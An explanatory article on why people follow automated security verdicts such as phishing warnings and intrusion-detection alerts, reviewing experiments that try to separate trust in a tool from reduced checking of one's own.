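# Why People Follow Automated Security Verdicts: Trust in the Tool or Less Checking of Their Own

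## What is an advisory security verdict, and what does it mean to follow one?

An advisory security tool examines an item such as an email, a file or a web link, gives a verdict of safe or dangerous, and leaves the decision about the item to a person. Spam filters, malware scanners, phishing detectors and the AI agents that sort alerts for security teams often work this way. Phishing is fraud in which the sender of a message poses as a bank, a colleague or a supplier to get the recipient to open a link, pay a bill or give up a password.

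Gmail, Google's email service, displays such verdicts as coloured banners. Suppose an accounts clerk at a university opens an invoice from a supplier who has never written before and finds a yellow banner above it. According to the University of Michigan's *Google Mail Banners Warn of Suspicious Email*, a recipient who was expecting the email and knows the sender can ignore the banner or click "Looks safe", while one who suspects phishing can click "Report phishing". Gmail puts a red banner on messages that other recipients have reported. Brown University's *How to identify external and suspicious emails in Google Mail* explains that a similar yellow banner appears when Google cannot confirm that a message came from the domain in the sender's address. Brown also advises people who must act on a suspicious message to verify the sender's identity through a separate channel, such as a new email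 or chat. Verifying the sender is a form of scrutiny, the person's own examination of the item, which can be as slight as a second look at a link. Many messages carry no banner, and the clerk may well take that as a verdict of "safe".

Most email systems deliver the messages that they classify as phishing with low confidence, attach a warning, and let the recipient decide. In *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?*, Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025) explain that most providers do not delete every suspicious message because no existing filter detects phishing perfectly. A filter that lets fewer phishing emails through also tends to stop more legitimate ones.

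Email providers block messages when they are highly confident that the messages are malicious. Microsoft's *Secure by default* describes a mail service that quarantines malware and high-confidence phishing, and cites a low rate of wrongly stopped mail as part of the reason. By default, only administrators can release these messages. Microsoft's data indicate that users are 30 times more likely to click a malicious link in the Junk folder than in quarantine. That figure probably reflects access more than judgement, since anyone can open their own Junk folder, but it gives some idea of the risk of leaving the choice to people. An advisory verdict on an email therefore often concerns a doubtful case, and a coloured banner doesn't show how doubtful it is.

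### What a flag and an all-clear are worth

A tool raises a false alarm when it labels a harmless item dangerous, and a miss occurs when it labels a dangerous item safe or gives no alarm. How much a person can rely on its verdicts depends on how often it makes each error and on the base rate, the share of all items that are dangerous.

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 emails, 20 are phishing, a base rate of 2%. The tool catches 90% of the phishing emails and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980.

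| | Phishing | Legitimate | Total | Verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 | 27% |
| Cleared | 2 | 931 | 933 | 99.8% |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | |

On the same batch of mail, nearly three in four of this tool's flags are wrong, while almost all of its all-clears are right. Its overall accuracy, 949 correct verdicts in 1,000, does not show this difference.

Researchers have names for the two percentages, which Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), define as conditional probabilities. The positive predictive value is the probability that a danger exists given an alarm; the negative predictive value is the probability that none exists given no alarm. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of dangerous items that the tool catches and *f* the share of harmless items that it flags, Bayes' theorem gives

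positive predictive value = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

negative predictive value = (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) / ((1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *b*(1 − *h*)).

With *b* = 0.02, most flags are wrong, because 5% of the 980 harmless emails is more than 90% of the 20 harmful ones. If the base rate rises to 20%, as might happen in a mailbox under attack, the same tool's flags are right 82% of the time, while the accuracy of its all-clears falls to 97.4%.

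The flags in the first example are still useful to the clerk. The email had a 2% chance of being dangerous before the tool examined it, and a flag multiplies that chance by more than thirteen. The all-clears are so often right largely because few emails are dangerous. Even a tool that never flagged anything would be right in 98% of its all-clears. This tool's all-clear lowers the chance of danger from 20 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000.

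The designer of an aid typically sets the threshold at which it raises an alarm, as Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) note in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, and so chooses the balance between the two errors. If a more sensitive setting caught 19 of the 20 phishing emails and flagged 10% of the legitimate ones, it would stop one more attack but raise 49 more false alarms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, who studied automation in aircraft and other workplaces, argued that designers often settle this trade-off without considering the base rate. The resulting false alarms are a common cause of what they called disuse, the neglect or underuse of automation. An example is an employee who no longer reads the yellow banner after seeing it on every new supplier's first email. They called the opposite problem, relying on automation too much, misuse. An example is an analyst who closes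 an alert because a scanner found nothing in a password-protected attachment that it could not open.

### Trust and following

Misuse and disuse describe conduct. The field uses the word trust for what the employee or analyst thinks of the tool. Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which spans psychology, sociology and engineering, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

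Not everyone uses "trust" this way. Some of the definitions that Lee and See collect treat it as a willingness to expose oneself to risk, and others as the state of being exposed. Lee and See use a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They class trust as an attitude and using the automation as a behaviour. They separate the two because a researcher who infers trust directly from behaviour will attribute to it the effects of workload, self-confidence and lack of time. On their account, trust guides what people do with automation but does not fully determine it.

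Following a verdict means deciding in line with it, for whatever reason. The clerk may trust Gmail's filter and still telephone the supplier, because the university requires a call before any first payment. Or the clerk may have little trust in the filter and follow it anyway, because forty invoices are waiting. Lee and See also judge trust by its calibration, meaning how closely it matches what the automation can do. Someone who believes that nine in ten of the flags in the example are right trusts the flags too much, and may also trust the all-clears too little.

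That last possibility is one reason to distinguish two kinds of following, which Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, called compliance and reliance. Compliance here means acting on an alarm, as when the clerk sees the banner and reports the invoice. Reliance means taking no precaution when the tool is silent or gives a "safe" label, as when the clerk sees no banner and opens the attachment. (Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly, for any use of automation, and people in offices usually use "user compliance" for both responses.) As Wiczorek and colleagues summarise Meyer's analysis, compliance ought to depend only on how often alarms are right, and reliance only on how often silence is right.

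People's reliance on "no threat" verdicts can depend on how accurate the "threat" verdicts are. As a stand-in for luggage screening, Wiczorek and colleagues had 60 students look at a blurred grid of nine digits for two seconds and judge whether it contained a 3. In some rounds, a red cue ("threat") or a green cue ("no threat") came first. Compliance with red cues stayed about the same whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time, but reliance on green cues changed with the accuracy of the red ones. When only 75% of red cues were right, the students showed no reliance on green cues, although 90% of the green cues were correct.

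Dixon and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with 32 students who steered a moving target on a screen while an aid watched a gauge for them. Students whose aid gave many false alarms steered worse even while it was silent, which suggests that they had begun to watch the gauge themselves. An aid that often missed failures appeared to reduce only reliance. Compliance and reliance seem to be distinct but overlapping responses. In both experiments, though, participants learned after every trial whether they had answered correctly, while the clerk who deletes a flagged invoice may never learn whether it was genuine.

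Wiczorek and colleagues also compared each response with rounds in which the students had no cues, a precaution that many counts of "user compliance" lack. The agreement rate, the share of decisions that match the verdict, includes decisions people would have made anyway, such as when a clerk would have deleted the invoice without the banner. A high rate therefore does not by itself show that the verdict influenced anyone.

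### Automation bias

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied pilots and students in simulated cockpits and described automation bias, the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for information. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors that result. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not detect it. For example, no warning banner appears, and a clerk fails to notice that a link leads to a misspelt version of the bank's address. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong directive or warning, as when a scanner labels the payroll program malicious and a technician deletes it.

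Skitka's definition of a commission error covers two different failures. The technician may have acted on the label without checking it against other information, or despite other information that contradicted it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) base their philosophical analysis in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* on this difference. In weak automation bias, the person follows the cue, or its absence, without consulting contrary evidence that was readily accessible. In strong automation bias, the person knows of the contrary evidence and follows the cue anyway. They regard the weak form as something close to negligence and the strong form as deference, an unwarranted transfer of trust to the machine. Both forms require that contrary evidence was available to the person. If no inspection the clerk could make would reveal the malicious code in a file, opening it after a clean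 scan is bad luck rather than automation bias.

Jovchevski and colleagues find two explanations for these two forms in the research literature. The cognitive-heuristic account holds that people habitually save mental effort, so they accept a verdict instead of checking for themselves. The overtrust account holds that people believe the system is more capable than it is.

An experiment in Skitka's report makes it hard to explain inattention by overtrust alone. Eighty students performed a simulated flight task with 100 events to notice, and some of them had an aid that announced all but six. Of those six, the students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, and the students without it missed 0.18. Yet the students with the aid underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. These estimates came from a questionnaire after the task, and 81% may still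 be enough trust for someone busy flying to pay less attention, so the result weakens the link between overtrust and inattention but does not rule it out. The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

The current general view includes both explanations. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research written with guidance from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. They write that people may follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of error, or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own. They cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely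 to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, and also when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. The effect of effort does not necessarily mean that participants checked less, because some may have noticed a mistake and left it to avoid the work of correcting it.

With a security tool, all these routes can end in the same click. Suppose two clerks each receive a fraudulent invoice with no warning banner and pay it. One noticed that the bank details were new, hesitated, and decided that Gmail would have flagged a fraud. The other never looked at the bank details. The mail server's record of their clicks would look the same. A lesson on how often filters miss phishing might have changed the first clerk's mind, but the second had no doubt for it to strengthen. Many real cases will fall between these two, because trusting a filter is a reason to stop looking. A third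 clerk might skip the bank details because the filter has been right for years. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know what each clerk examined before deciding and what each believed about the tool.

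## How often do people follow the verdict, including when it is wrong?

In many experiments people follow most of an advisory tool's verdicts, and in some they follow most of the wrong verdicts too. The figures vary widely, partly because the tasks differ and partly because researchers count different things.

One detailed measurement comes from a simulated naval task. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, asked 126 people to find the one hostile ship among six. Participants moved their own ship and watched how the six ships moved. The hostile ship either hunted them, by closing the distance, or shadowed them, by copying their moves. The other five moved independently. About a quarter of every ship's moves were random, so no single move was enough to identify the hostile one. Participants could stop after five moves or continue up to 35, and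 then had to identify the hostile ship and say whether it was hunting or shadowing. After each round, they learned whether they were right.

Participants played eight rounds alone, 16 with an aid, and two more alone. From the sixth move onward, the aid highlighted the ship that its algorithm ranked as the most likely threat. The highlighted ship was the hostile one in 87% of the aided rounds. Participants chose the highlighted ship in 87% of those rounds (the same figure by coincidence) and in 71% of the rounds in which the highlight was wrong.

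These rates imply that participants accepted about 89% of the correct highlights. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they still accepted too many wrong highlights and rejected too many correct ones. They overrode the aid in 13% of rounds, and the same rates imply that about seven in ten of those overrides rejected a correct highlight. With the aid they got 75% of rounds right, about 25 points more than without it. They named the right behaviour 93% of the time once they had the right ship, so accepting every highlight would have raised their score to roughly 81%.

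Participants also gathered less evidence with the aid, making 15.9 moves per round compared with 20.0 without it. Half of them saw a reason beside each highlight, such as the number of recent moves the ship had spent shadowing them. These participants reported more trust in the aid (5.49 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.03 for the others), but they agreed with it at almost the same rate (88% compared with 86%).

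Other experiments outside security show a similar pattern. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants took an aid's advice in 68% of the trials in which it was wrong, and an earlier experiment by Wickens and colleagues found 85%. Differences in trust explained only about a fifth of the variation in how often participants took the aid's advice. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people compared pairs of faces with the help of a face-recognition system. Those who said they trusted the system improved their accuracy more by using it, but also seemed to accept more of its errors.

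### A phishing detector that is right 60% or 90% of the time

In *Automation Error Type and Methods of Communicating Automation Reliability Affect Trust*, Chen, Mishler and Hu (2021) asked 510 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to each classify 20 emails as phishing or legitimate with advice from a detector. The detector was right about either 90% of the emails (two errors) or 60% (eight errors). Each participant saw either only false alarms or only misses. The researchers told some participants the exact percentage and gave some of them feedback as they worked.

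Participants agreed less often with a detector that raised false alarms than with one that missed phishing, although both were right equally often. When the 60% detector made only misses, people agreed with it more than its record justified. This was the clearest problem, and feedback reduced it.

A likely reason is that without feedback, as in most office mailboxes, a person who accepts a "legitimate" label on a phishing email usually sees nothing to suggest a mistake. With feedback, the person learns of the mistake at once, and eight such corrections in 20 emails make it hard to overlook that the detector is poor. Stating the percentage alone did not make participants more accurate. Two earlier experiments on phishing detection had similar results. *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Mishler and colleagues, 2018) found that feedback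 improved the calibration of people's trust, both in what they did and in what they said, whereas stating the reliability raised only the trust they reported.

Following a detector that is only 60% reliable can be worse than having none. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research finding that an aid may cause more errors than it prevents when its reliability is below about 70% to 75%. That range is a rule of thumb from other tasks, and the threshold for email depends on how well people judge emails without help.

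### Agreement that would have happened anyway

None of these agreement rates measures the tool's influence, because a person and a tool that are both usually right will usually agree. Suppose a clerk working alone judges 75% of emails correctly, a detector judges 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. For 1,000 emails the result would be:

| | Detector right | Detector wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
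| Clerk right | 675 | 75 | 750 |
| Clerk wrong | 225 | 25 | 250 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Because there are only two possible answers, the clerk and the detector agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. They agree on 700 of 1,000 emails (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%) even if the clerk never sees the detector's verdict.

Now suppose the clerk does see the verdicts and agrees with 85% of them. If *C* is the agreement expected by coincidence and *A* the agreement observed, and if the clerk only ever changes an answer towards the detector's, the share of disagreements that the clerk gives up is

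(*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

Here that is 15 points out of 30, so the detector changed the clerk's mind in half of the cases where it could have.

Even this correction assumes that the errors are independent, but a well-made phishing email may fool both the detector and the clerk. If all 100 of the detector's errors fell among the 250 emails that the clerk also gets wrong, the two would agree on 85% of emails by coincidence alone, and the observed rate would be compatible with no influence at all.

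A low base rate of malicious email inflates agreement further. The tool in the earlier example cleared 933 of 1,000 emails, so a clerk who never read a banner and treated every message as safe would agree with 93% of its verdicts. Agreement rates from real mailboxes therefore mean little unless a study reports them separately for flags and all-clears.

Coincidence probably explains much less of the agreement in Patton and colleagues' experiment. Someone who finds the right ship about half the time, and spreads wrong guesses evenly over the other five, would pick a wrongly highlighted ship in roughly one round in ten. Participants picked it in 71% of such rounds. The rate expected by coincidence is probably somewhat higher than one in ten, because a harmless ship whose random moves looked hostile could mislead both the participant and the algorithm, but it would still be far below 71%.

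The simplest way to estimate a tool's influence is to compare its users with a control group that works without it. If 30% of people open a certain phishing email when they have no advice, and 60% open it when it is labeled "safe", the label accounts for the difference of 30 percentage points. This is an average effect, so it doesn't show whose decisions changed. The result also depends on what the control group receives. In *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, which had 489 participants, the control group received generic advice, so the comparison measures what advice about the particular email adds.

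Another approach is to ask for an answer first, then give the advice, and count who switches. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of research methods, describes studies that count compliance only when a person's first answer and the tool's recommendation conflict. Switching shows that the advice influenced an individual decision, which agreement alone cannot show. But people who must answer first have to look at the item first, which suppresses much of the automation bias that many researchers want to study. A clerk who would normally see no warning banner and open the attachment has to read the email to take part.

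Planted errors, which are wrong verdicts that experimenters insert on purpose, avoid this drawback because the advice can come with the item. They also need a baseline. In the table above, the clerk alone would share 25 of the detector's 100 errors, so agreement with a quarter of the planted errors would not show that the detector influenced the clerk. Researchers can also plant only a limited number of errors. A detector that is right 90% of the time makes only two errors in 20 emails, too few for researchers to learn much about any one person. A detector that makes many more errors is a different tool, and people may learn to doubt it.

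### Acting on a warning without believing it

None of these measures separates people's actions from their opinions, but people can act on a warning they think is wrong. Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, recorded both. Their tool reads a conversation as it develops and warns of scams that take time, such as a stranger building a romance over weeks before asking for money. In one of their two user studies, 45 people used the tool on a mix of scam and ordinary conversations, and they agreed with it at least partly in 86.3% of their 540 judgments.

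The tool gave a scam warning in 270 of these cases. People then disagreed with the warning, fully or partly, in about a third of their judgments, yet 86.7% of their responses were safe actions.

| Opinion of the warning | Judgments | Chose a safe action | Continued the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 179 | 89.4% | 7.3% |
| Partly agreed | 58 | 89.7% | 0% |
| Disagreed | 33 | 66.7% | 21.2% |

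The remaining responses were "not sure". People who partly agreed with the warning acted as safely as those who fully agreed. Of the 33 outright disagreements, 22 still ended in a safe action. This makes sense if pausing to verify takes little effort and a scam could cost someone their savings. However, in 13 responses, people accepted the warning but carried on with the conversation.

People acted as if they accepted nearly nine in ten warnings, but they fully agreed with about two in three. The first figure is closer to the rate at which people followed the warnings, though neither figure measures trust.

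It is also unclear how many of the safe actions the warnings caused, because every participant in this study had the tool. In Adnan and colleagues' other study, 100 different people worked without it, and 83% said they would pause and verify through an official channel when a conversation involved pressure, secrecy or an urgent payment. Because the question and the people differed, the gap between the two studies' percentages does not measure the tool's effect. Still, many people appear to be cautious without any warning. Of the users' 116 correct detections, 12.9% also came earlier in the conversation than the tool's own, so its warning cannot have prompted those.

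Self-reported trust rose from 3.89 to 4.60 out of five over the session. Adnan and colleagues are sceptical of this result because no participant's rating fell on any of the four attitudes they measured, which looks more like a wish to give agreeable answers than a real change of mind.

### Why people sometimes reject correct advice

There is also evidence that people follow security tools too little. *It's not just about accuracy* (Schuetz, Steelman and Syler, 2022) examines why users hesitate to rely on anti-phishing tools. The University of Arkansas' summary of that work, *Phishing for Billions*, describes users who prefer their own judgement even when the software is almost perfectly accurate. According to a shorter account of the same title from SoS-VO, a network of security researchers, accuracy increases reliance, but experience matters too. Frequent correct alerts build trust in a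 tool, while repeated false ones lead people to disregard it.

An experiment on military decisions appears to show rejection on a larger scale. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy's. In most rounds, they then received advice described as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so about half of it was wrong.

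In the easier rounds with AI advice, participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of these rounds, and the cadets in 3.9%. The public rejected correct advice in 45.1%, and the cadets in 44.4%. On the face of it, people turned down good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice.

The comparison is less lopsided than it looks because both percentages are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. In rounds with wrong advice, the public followed it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%, after adjustment for differences between participants. The rejection figure has a more serious problem because Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched answers. The number of rounds in their analysis suggests that it includes rounds in which the advice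 confirmed the first answer. If so, a participant who identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers also caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The low rate of switching to wrong answers is therefore stronger evidence against general deference to the AI than the high rate of rejection is.

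That low rate differs from the 71% in the naval task partly because it counts only participants who switched their answer. Those whose first answer was already wrong agreed with the wrong advice from the start, so they had no reason to switch and were not counted. In the practice rounds, the public identified only 52% of aircraft correctly and the cadets 77%. If their first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate, 48% of the public's first answers already matched the wrong advice. Adding the 18% who switched gives a final agreement of about 66%, close to the 71%. The same calculation for the cadets gives about 31%. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but they show how much a reported rate can depend on whether researchers count agreement or switching.

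A real difference in influence probably remains, because coincidence explains much of the public's 66% and little of the 71%. One likely cause is when the advice came. Kahn and colleagues' participants had examined the aircraft and committed to an answer before they received the AI's advice, while the naval aid highlighted a ship when many participants were still gathering evidence. An email banner arrives with the message, so the naval task is closer to reading email in this respect.

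The tasks also differed in difficulty. Comparing a picture with three features in a guide is much easier than remembering how six ships moved over 20 turns, and people have more reason to rely on an aid when they cannot do the job well alone. The advice differed in quality too. The naval aid was right in 87% of rounds, and participants could learn this from the feedback. The aircraft advice was right about half the time, no better than chance, so people lost nothing by ignoring it. In half of the cases, the researchers introduced the aircraft adviser as still undergoing testing. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they heard that it had undergone extensive testing, while the public's switching hardly changed.

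Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training may explain the cadets' better results, but the two groups differed in many other ways, and the public answered in 2022 while the cadets answered in 2025. Within the combined sample, neither AI background nor practice score predicted who would follow wrong advice. The larger survey from which the public sample came did find a link with AI background. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, found that among 9,000 adults, those with the least exposure to AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little exposure were the most likely to over-rely on it, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

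Stakes may also matter. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people grow more cautious about trusting algorithms as a decision becomes more serious. But the stakes in the aircraft and naval experiments were imaginary, and the researchers did not vary them. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises an experiment by Chen, Zahedi and colleagues that did vary the stakes. Its 865 participants used phishing-website detectors that differed in accuracy, and faced outcomes that differed in severity. Trust matched the detector's performance better when the detector was more accurate, and worse when the possible harm was greater. A poorer match could mean too much trust or too little, so the result does not show whether higher stakes make people follow a detector more or less.

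## How can trust be told apart from reduced scrutiny?

Two accounts could explain why people follow a tool that is usually right. On the trust account, the tool's good record raises people's trust, so they check less. On the low-effort account, a usable verdict reduces checking directly, without necessarily changing people's opinion of the tool. An answer is already on the screen, finding another takes work, and people may feel that the tool has taken on part of the responsibility.

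Trust in the tool and reduced scrutiny can both lead a user to the same click, so a researcher has to measure trust and scrutiny separately. High or low trust can occur with either high or low scrutiny.

| | High scrutiny | Low scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | An analyst thinks highly of the malware scanner but opens every cleared file on an isolated test machine, because the bank's procedures require it. | A clerk believes that the mail filter catches every fraud and pays an invoice without looking at the bank details. |
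| Low trust | An analyst who has seen many false alarms reads the network logs behind each alert before acting on it. | An analyst doubts the scanner but has 200 alerts left at the end of a shift, and closes whatever it labels harmless. |

The trust account explains the clerk who pays and the analyst who reads the logs. It does not easily explain the other two people, whose scrutiny depends on a rule and a deadline respectively. Such cases may not be unusual at work. Malamas and Koutras point out that in security operations centres, procedures, legal duties and collaboration shape how staff interpret a tool's output and act on it.

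### What each account predicts

The accounts differ in what should happen when something other than the tool changes.

| Change | If trust drives checking | If effort drives checking |
|---|---|---|
| The stakes rise | People who doubt the tool check more; firm believers hardly change. | People check more, whatever they think of the tool. |
| Checking becomes cheaper | Checking hardly changes. | Checking rises while trust stays the same. |
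| People discover planted errors | Trust falls and checking rises, and both later return together. | Checking depends on what skipping it costs, and can change without trust or outlast a change in it. |

Raising the stakes is the weakest of these tests, because few people trust a filter completely. A clerk who thinks it is right 99% of the time still has far more reason to phone about a £50,000 payment than a £50 one. Making the check easier is a cleaner test. If the accounts software displayed a supplier's previous bank details beside each invoice, the clerk would have less work to do but would learn nothing new about the filter. More checking would then suggest that effort had been limiting the clerk's checks. Similarly, a manager who tells the clerk "you alone answer for this payment" changes the clerk's responsibility without changing the filter's record.

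Planting errors in a tool's verdicts can distinguish trust from reduced scrutiny only if people learn of the errors. Both explanations predict that someone who has stopped checking will miss an error. They differ on whether trust and checking change together once the person learns of it.

### What the measures miss

A trust questionnaire records people's opinions when they are asked, often after the task. On a widely used scale by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, respondents rate twelve statements, such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system is dependable", from 1 to 7. Their answers mean little if they interpret "the system" differently.

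Some researchers count agreement as trust. *In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) had people review a simulated classifier's image labels and used the percentage they agreed with as an "objective" measure of trust, alongside self-reports. But a person who studies every image and finds every label correct gets the same score as one who accepts every label without checking. Coincidental matches between a person's own judgment and the label also inflate the percentage.

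Scrutiny is easier to observe than trust. Researchers can log which files a person opens, how long they spend on each, and where they look. But to interpret these records, researchers need a standard for what counts as a sufficient check. A clerk who has learned that the account number is the detail that matters will open fewer documents than a beginner and may catch more fraud. Looking also doesn't guarantee attention. In one flight-simulator study, pilots looked at the display that showed the autopilot's mode and still failed to notice that the mode was wrong.

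Researchers can plant errors in a tool's verdicts to test whether people catch them, but this doesn't show why someone accepted a wrong verdict. The person may not have looked at the evidence, may have looked without taking anything in, or may have seen that it contradicted the verdict and deferred to the tool anyway.

Measuring both trust and scrutiny does not show whether one causes the other. Careless people might both rate a filter highly and check little. Such lasting differences between people can be large. In the simulated phishing campaigns at a US university that *Breaking Bad Email Habits* analyses, employees who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. After allowing for lasting differences between employees and for their earlier behaviour, the researchers attributed between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points of that gap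 of about 11 to the first click and the training page that followed it. A survey that finds less checking among people who trust their filter could also reflect differences between people, so it helps to assign people at random to a good tool or a poor one.

### An intrusion-detection experiment

Cain (2016) tested the link between trust and checking in a master's thesis at San José State University, *Trust and Complacency in Cyber Security*, after finding no earlier study that had done so among users of security tools at work. The participants were 101 first-year psychology students with no experience of intrusion detection systems, which compare network activity with its normal pattern and raise an alert when something deviates.

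Each student had a list of network events on a screen and a printed list of the system's alerts. Clicking an event opened a small window with more detail. The task was to write down every attack, with or without the system's help. Anomalous events made up 13% of the list. The system was 97.25% reliable for about half the students and 60% reliable for the others, and they learned from training slides which level to expect. Software counted their clicks, and at the end they filled in the twelve-statement trust questionnaire.

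Students with the better system clicked about 188 times on average, while those with the poorer one clicked about 397 times. (Cain reports these as "complacency" scores of 811.74 and 602.86, which are 1,000 minus the number of clicks.) Yet the students with the better system had a lower average trust score, 14.3 compared with 18.8.

Cain then tested whether trust was a mediator, meaning a link in the chain from reliability to checking. The test multiplies two estimates: the effect of reliability on trust, and the association between trust and complacency among people with equally reliable systems. In standardised units these were −0.28 and −0.07, so the part of the effect that ran through trust was

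(−0.28) × (−0.07) ≈ 0.02,

out of a total effect of 0.46. A Sobel test, which compares this product with its standard error, gave *p* = .481, so the data offer no support for mediation. (The printed *F* of 0.84 for reliability's effect on trust should be about 8.4. With a single predictor *F* is the square of *t*, and *t* was −2.89.)

The better system halved the checking but also lowered trust, which seems to count against the idea that people check less because they trust the tool more. Cain suggests that trust takes time and effort to form, and that students who rarely opened the logs had too little contact with the task to form any. In that case, checking would influence trust rather than the reverse. The experiment can't rule this out because the students rated their trust after they had finished clicking.

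It is also unclear what the trust score measured. Twelve statements rated from 1 to 7 should add up to at least 12, but the scores ran from 5 to 35, which is the range for five statements. Five of the twelve statements express distrust. If the score added up only those five, higher scores mean more distrust, not more trust as Cain writes. The students with the better system would then have trusted it more, as one would expect.

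Mediation would still fail after that correction, because the score had almost no association with clicking in either direction. The estimate is imprecise, however, as its *t* value implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.26 to 0.12. If the score did measure distrust, trust would account for about 0.07 of the total effect of 0.46 at the strongest association in that interval, and most of the drop in clicks would still have another explanation.

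Cain acknowledges other limits. Missing an attack on a simulated network had no consequences for the students, so accepting a few misses to finish sooner was reasonable. Some may not have understood that the alerts came from a system separate from the logs, in which case the questionnaire asked for their opinion of something they had not identified. The training may have added to the confusion, because one slide gave the alerts' reliability as 60% and then said that someone relying on them alone would catch 387 attacks and miss 39, a success rate of 91%. The students also performed poorly with both systems, and the better system did not help them significantly. *A Comparative Study of the Influence of Level of Automation* (Cooke, 2019), a later thesis from the same department, varied the reliability of an intrusion detection system among 60%, 80% and 95% for 172 students and also found no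 difference in their performance. Novices may be too unsure of what an attack looks like for such tasks to reveal much about how professionals use these tools.

The University of Arkansas describes research on anti-phishing tools in which people placed more trust in the more accurate tools. Cain interprets her students' trust scores as showing the reverse, with the least trust in the system that deserved the most. The anti-phishing research makes it hard to believe that trust is irrelevant to security tools, but it doesn't show how much of people's reliance on them comes from trust. A person who relies on an accurate detector may also have stopped inspecting emails for other reasons.

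### People who looked at the evidence and still erred

Cain counts clicks, so every opened log counts as scrutiny. A research group in Berlin has examined what people take in when they open the evidence. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to run a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, an aid named its cause for 42 of them, and the other 14 had to find it themselves. The students could verify a diagnosis by opening two to four readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. For the hardest faults, they also had to adjust the system and watch what happened. The researchers warned them that the aid could fail and told them to check its diagnoses.

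The aid was right 18 times in a row and then wrong. Of the 42 students, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly. Only seven of the 18 had skipped a necessary reading. The other eleven had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error slowed down over the contradictory readings, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual on each reading.

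A second experiment, with 88 students, examined this more closely. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had responded to a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had just seen. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Their reasons divided as follows:

| What the student had done | Students |
|---|---|
| Left at least one necessary reading unopened | 6 |
| Opened every necessary reading but could not report them correctly | 4 |
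| Opened and correctly reported every reading, and followed the aid anyway | 1 |

Three of the four who misreported the readings said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far below normal. The flow would have been normal if the aid's diagnosis had been correct, so they may have read what they expected, or filled a gap in memory from the diagnosis. All but four of the 77 students who had caught the error could recall all the readings they had opened.

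Manzey and colleagues call this looking but not seeing. It complicates the distinction Jovchevski and colleagues draw between people who never consult the contrary evidence and people who know of it but defer to the machine. These students consulted the evidence without taking in what it contained. Only one of the eleven clearly overruled the evidence in the aid's favour, which is the case that overtrust explains best. A clerk checking email would make the same mistake by hovering over every link without reading the addresses that appear.

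The second experiment also measured students' trust over four half-hour blocks, using a single question on a ten-point scale. Some students received a wrong diagnosis at the very start. Their trust fell sharply and then partly recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but stayed below that of students who had seen no failure. Their checking did not decline as their trust recovered. They opened 97.4% of the necessary readings over the session, compared with 92.0% for the others. Among students who had seen no failure, trust rose over the first three blocks without a significant decline in checking.

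If trust controlled checking from one moment to the next, the two should have changed together. That they didn't is probably the best evidence that one can change without the other, though checking was nearly complete in both groups and so had little room to vary. The early failure also helped students reject the wrong diagnosis at the end. Across this session and a shorter version of it, two of the 44 students who had experienced an early failure accepted that diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

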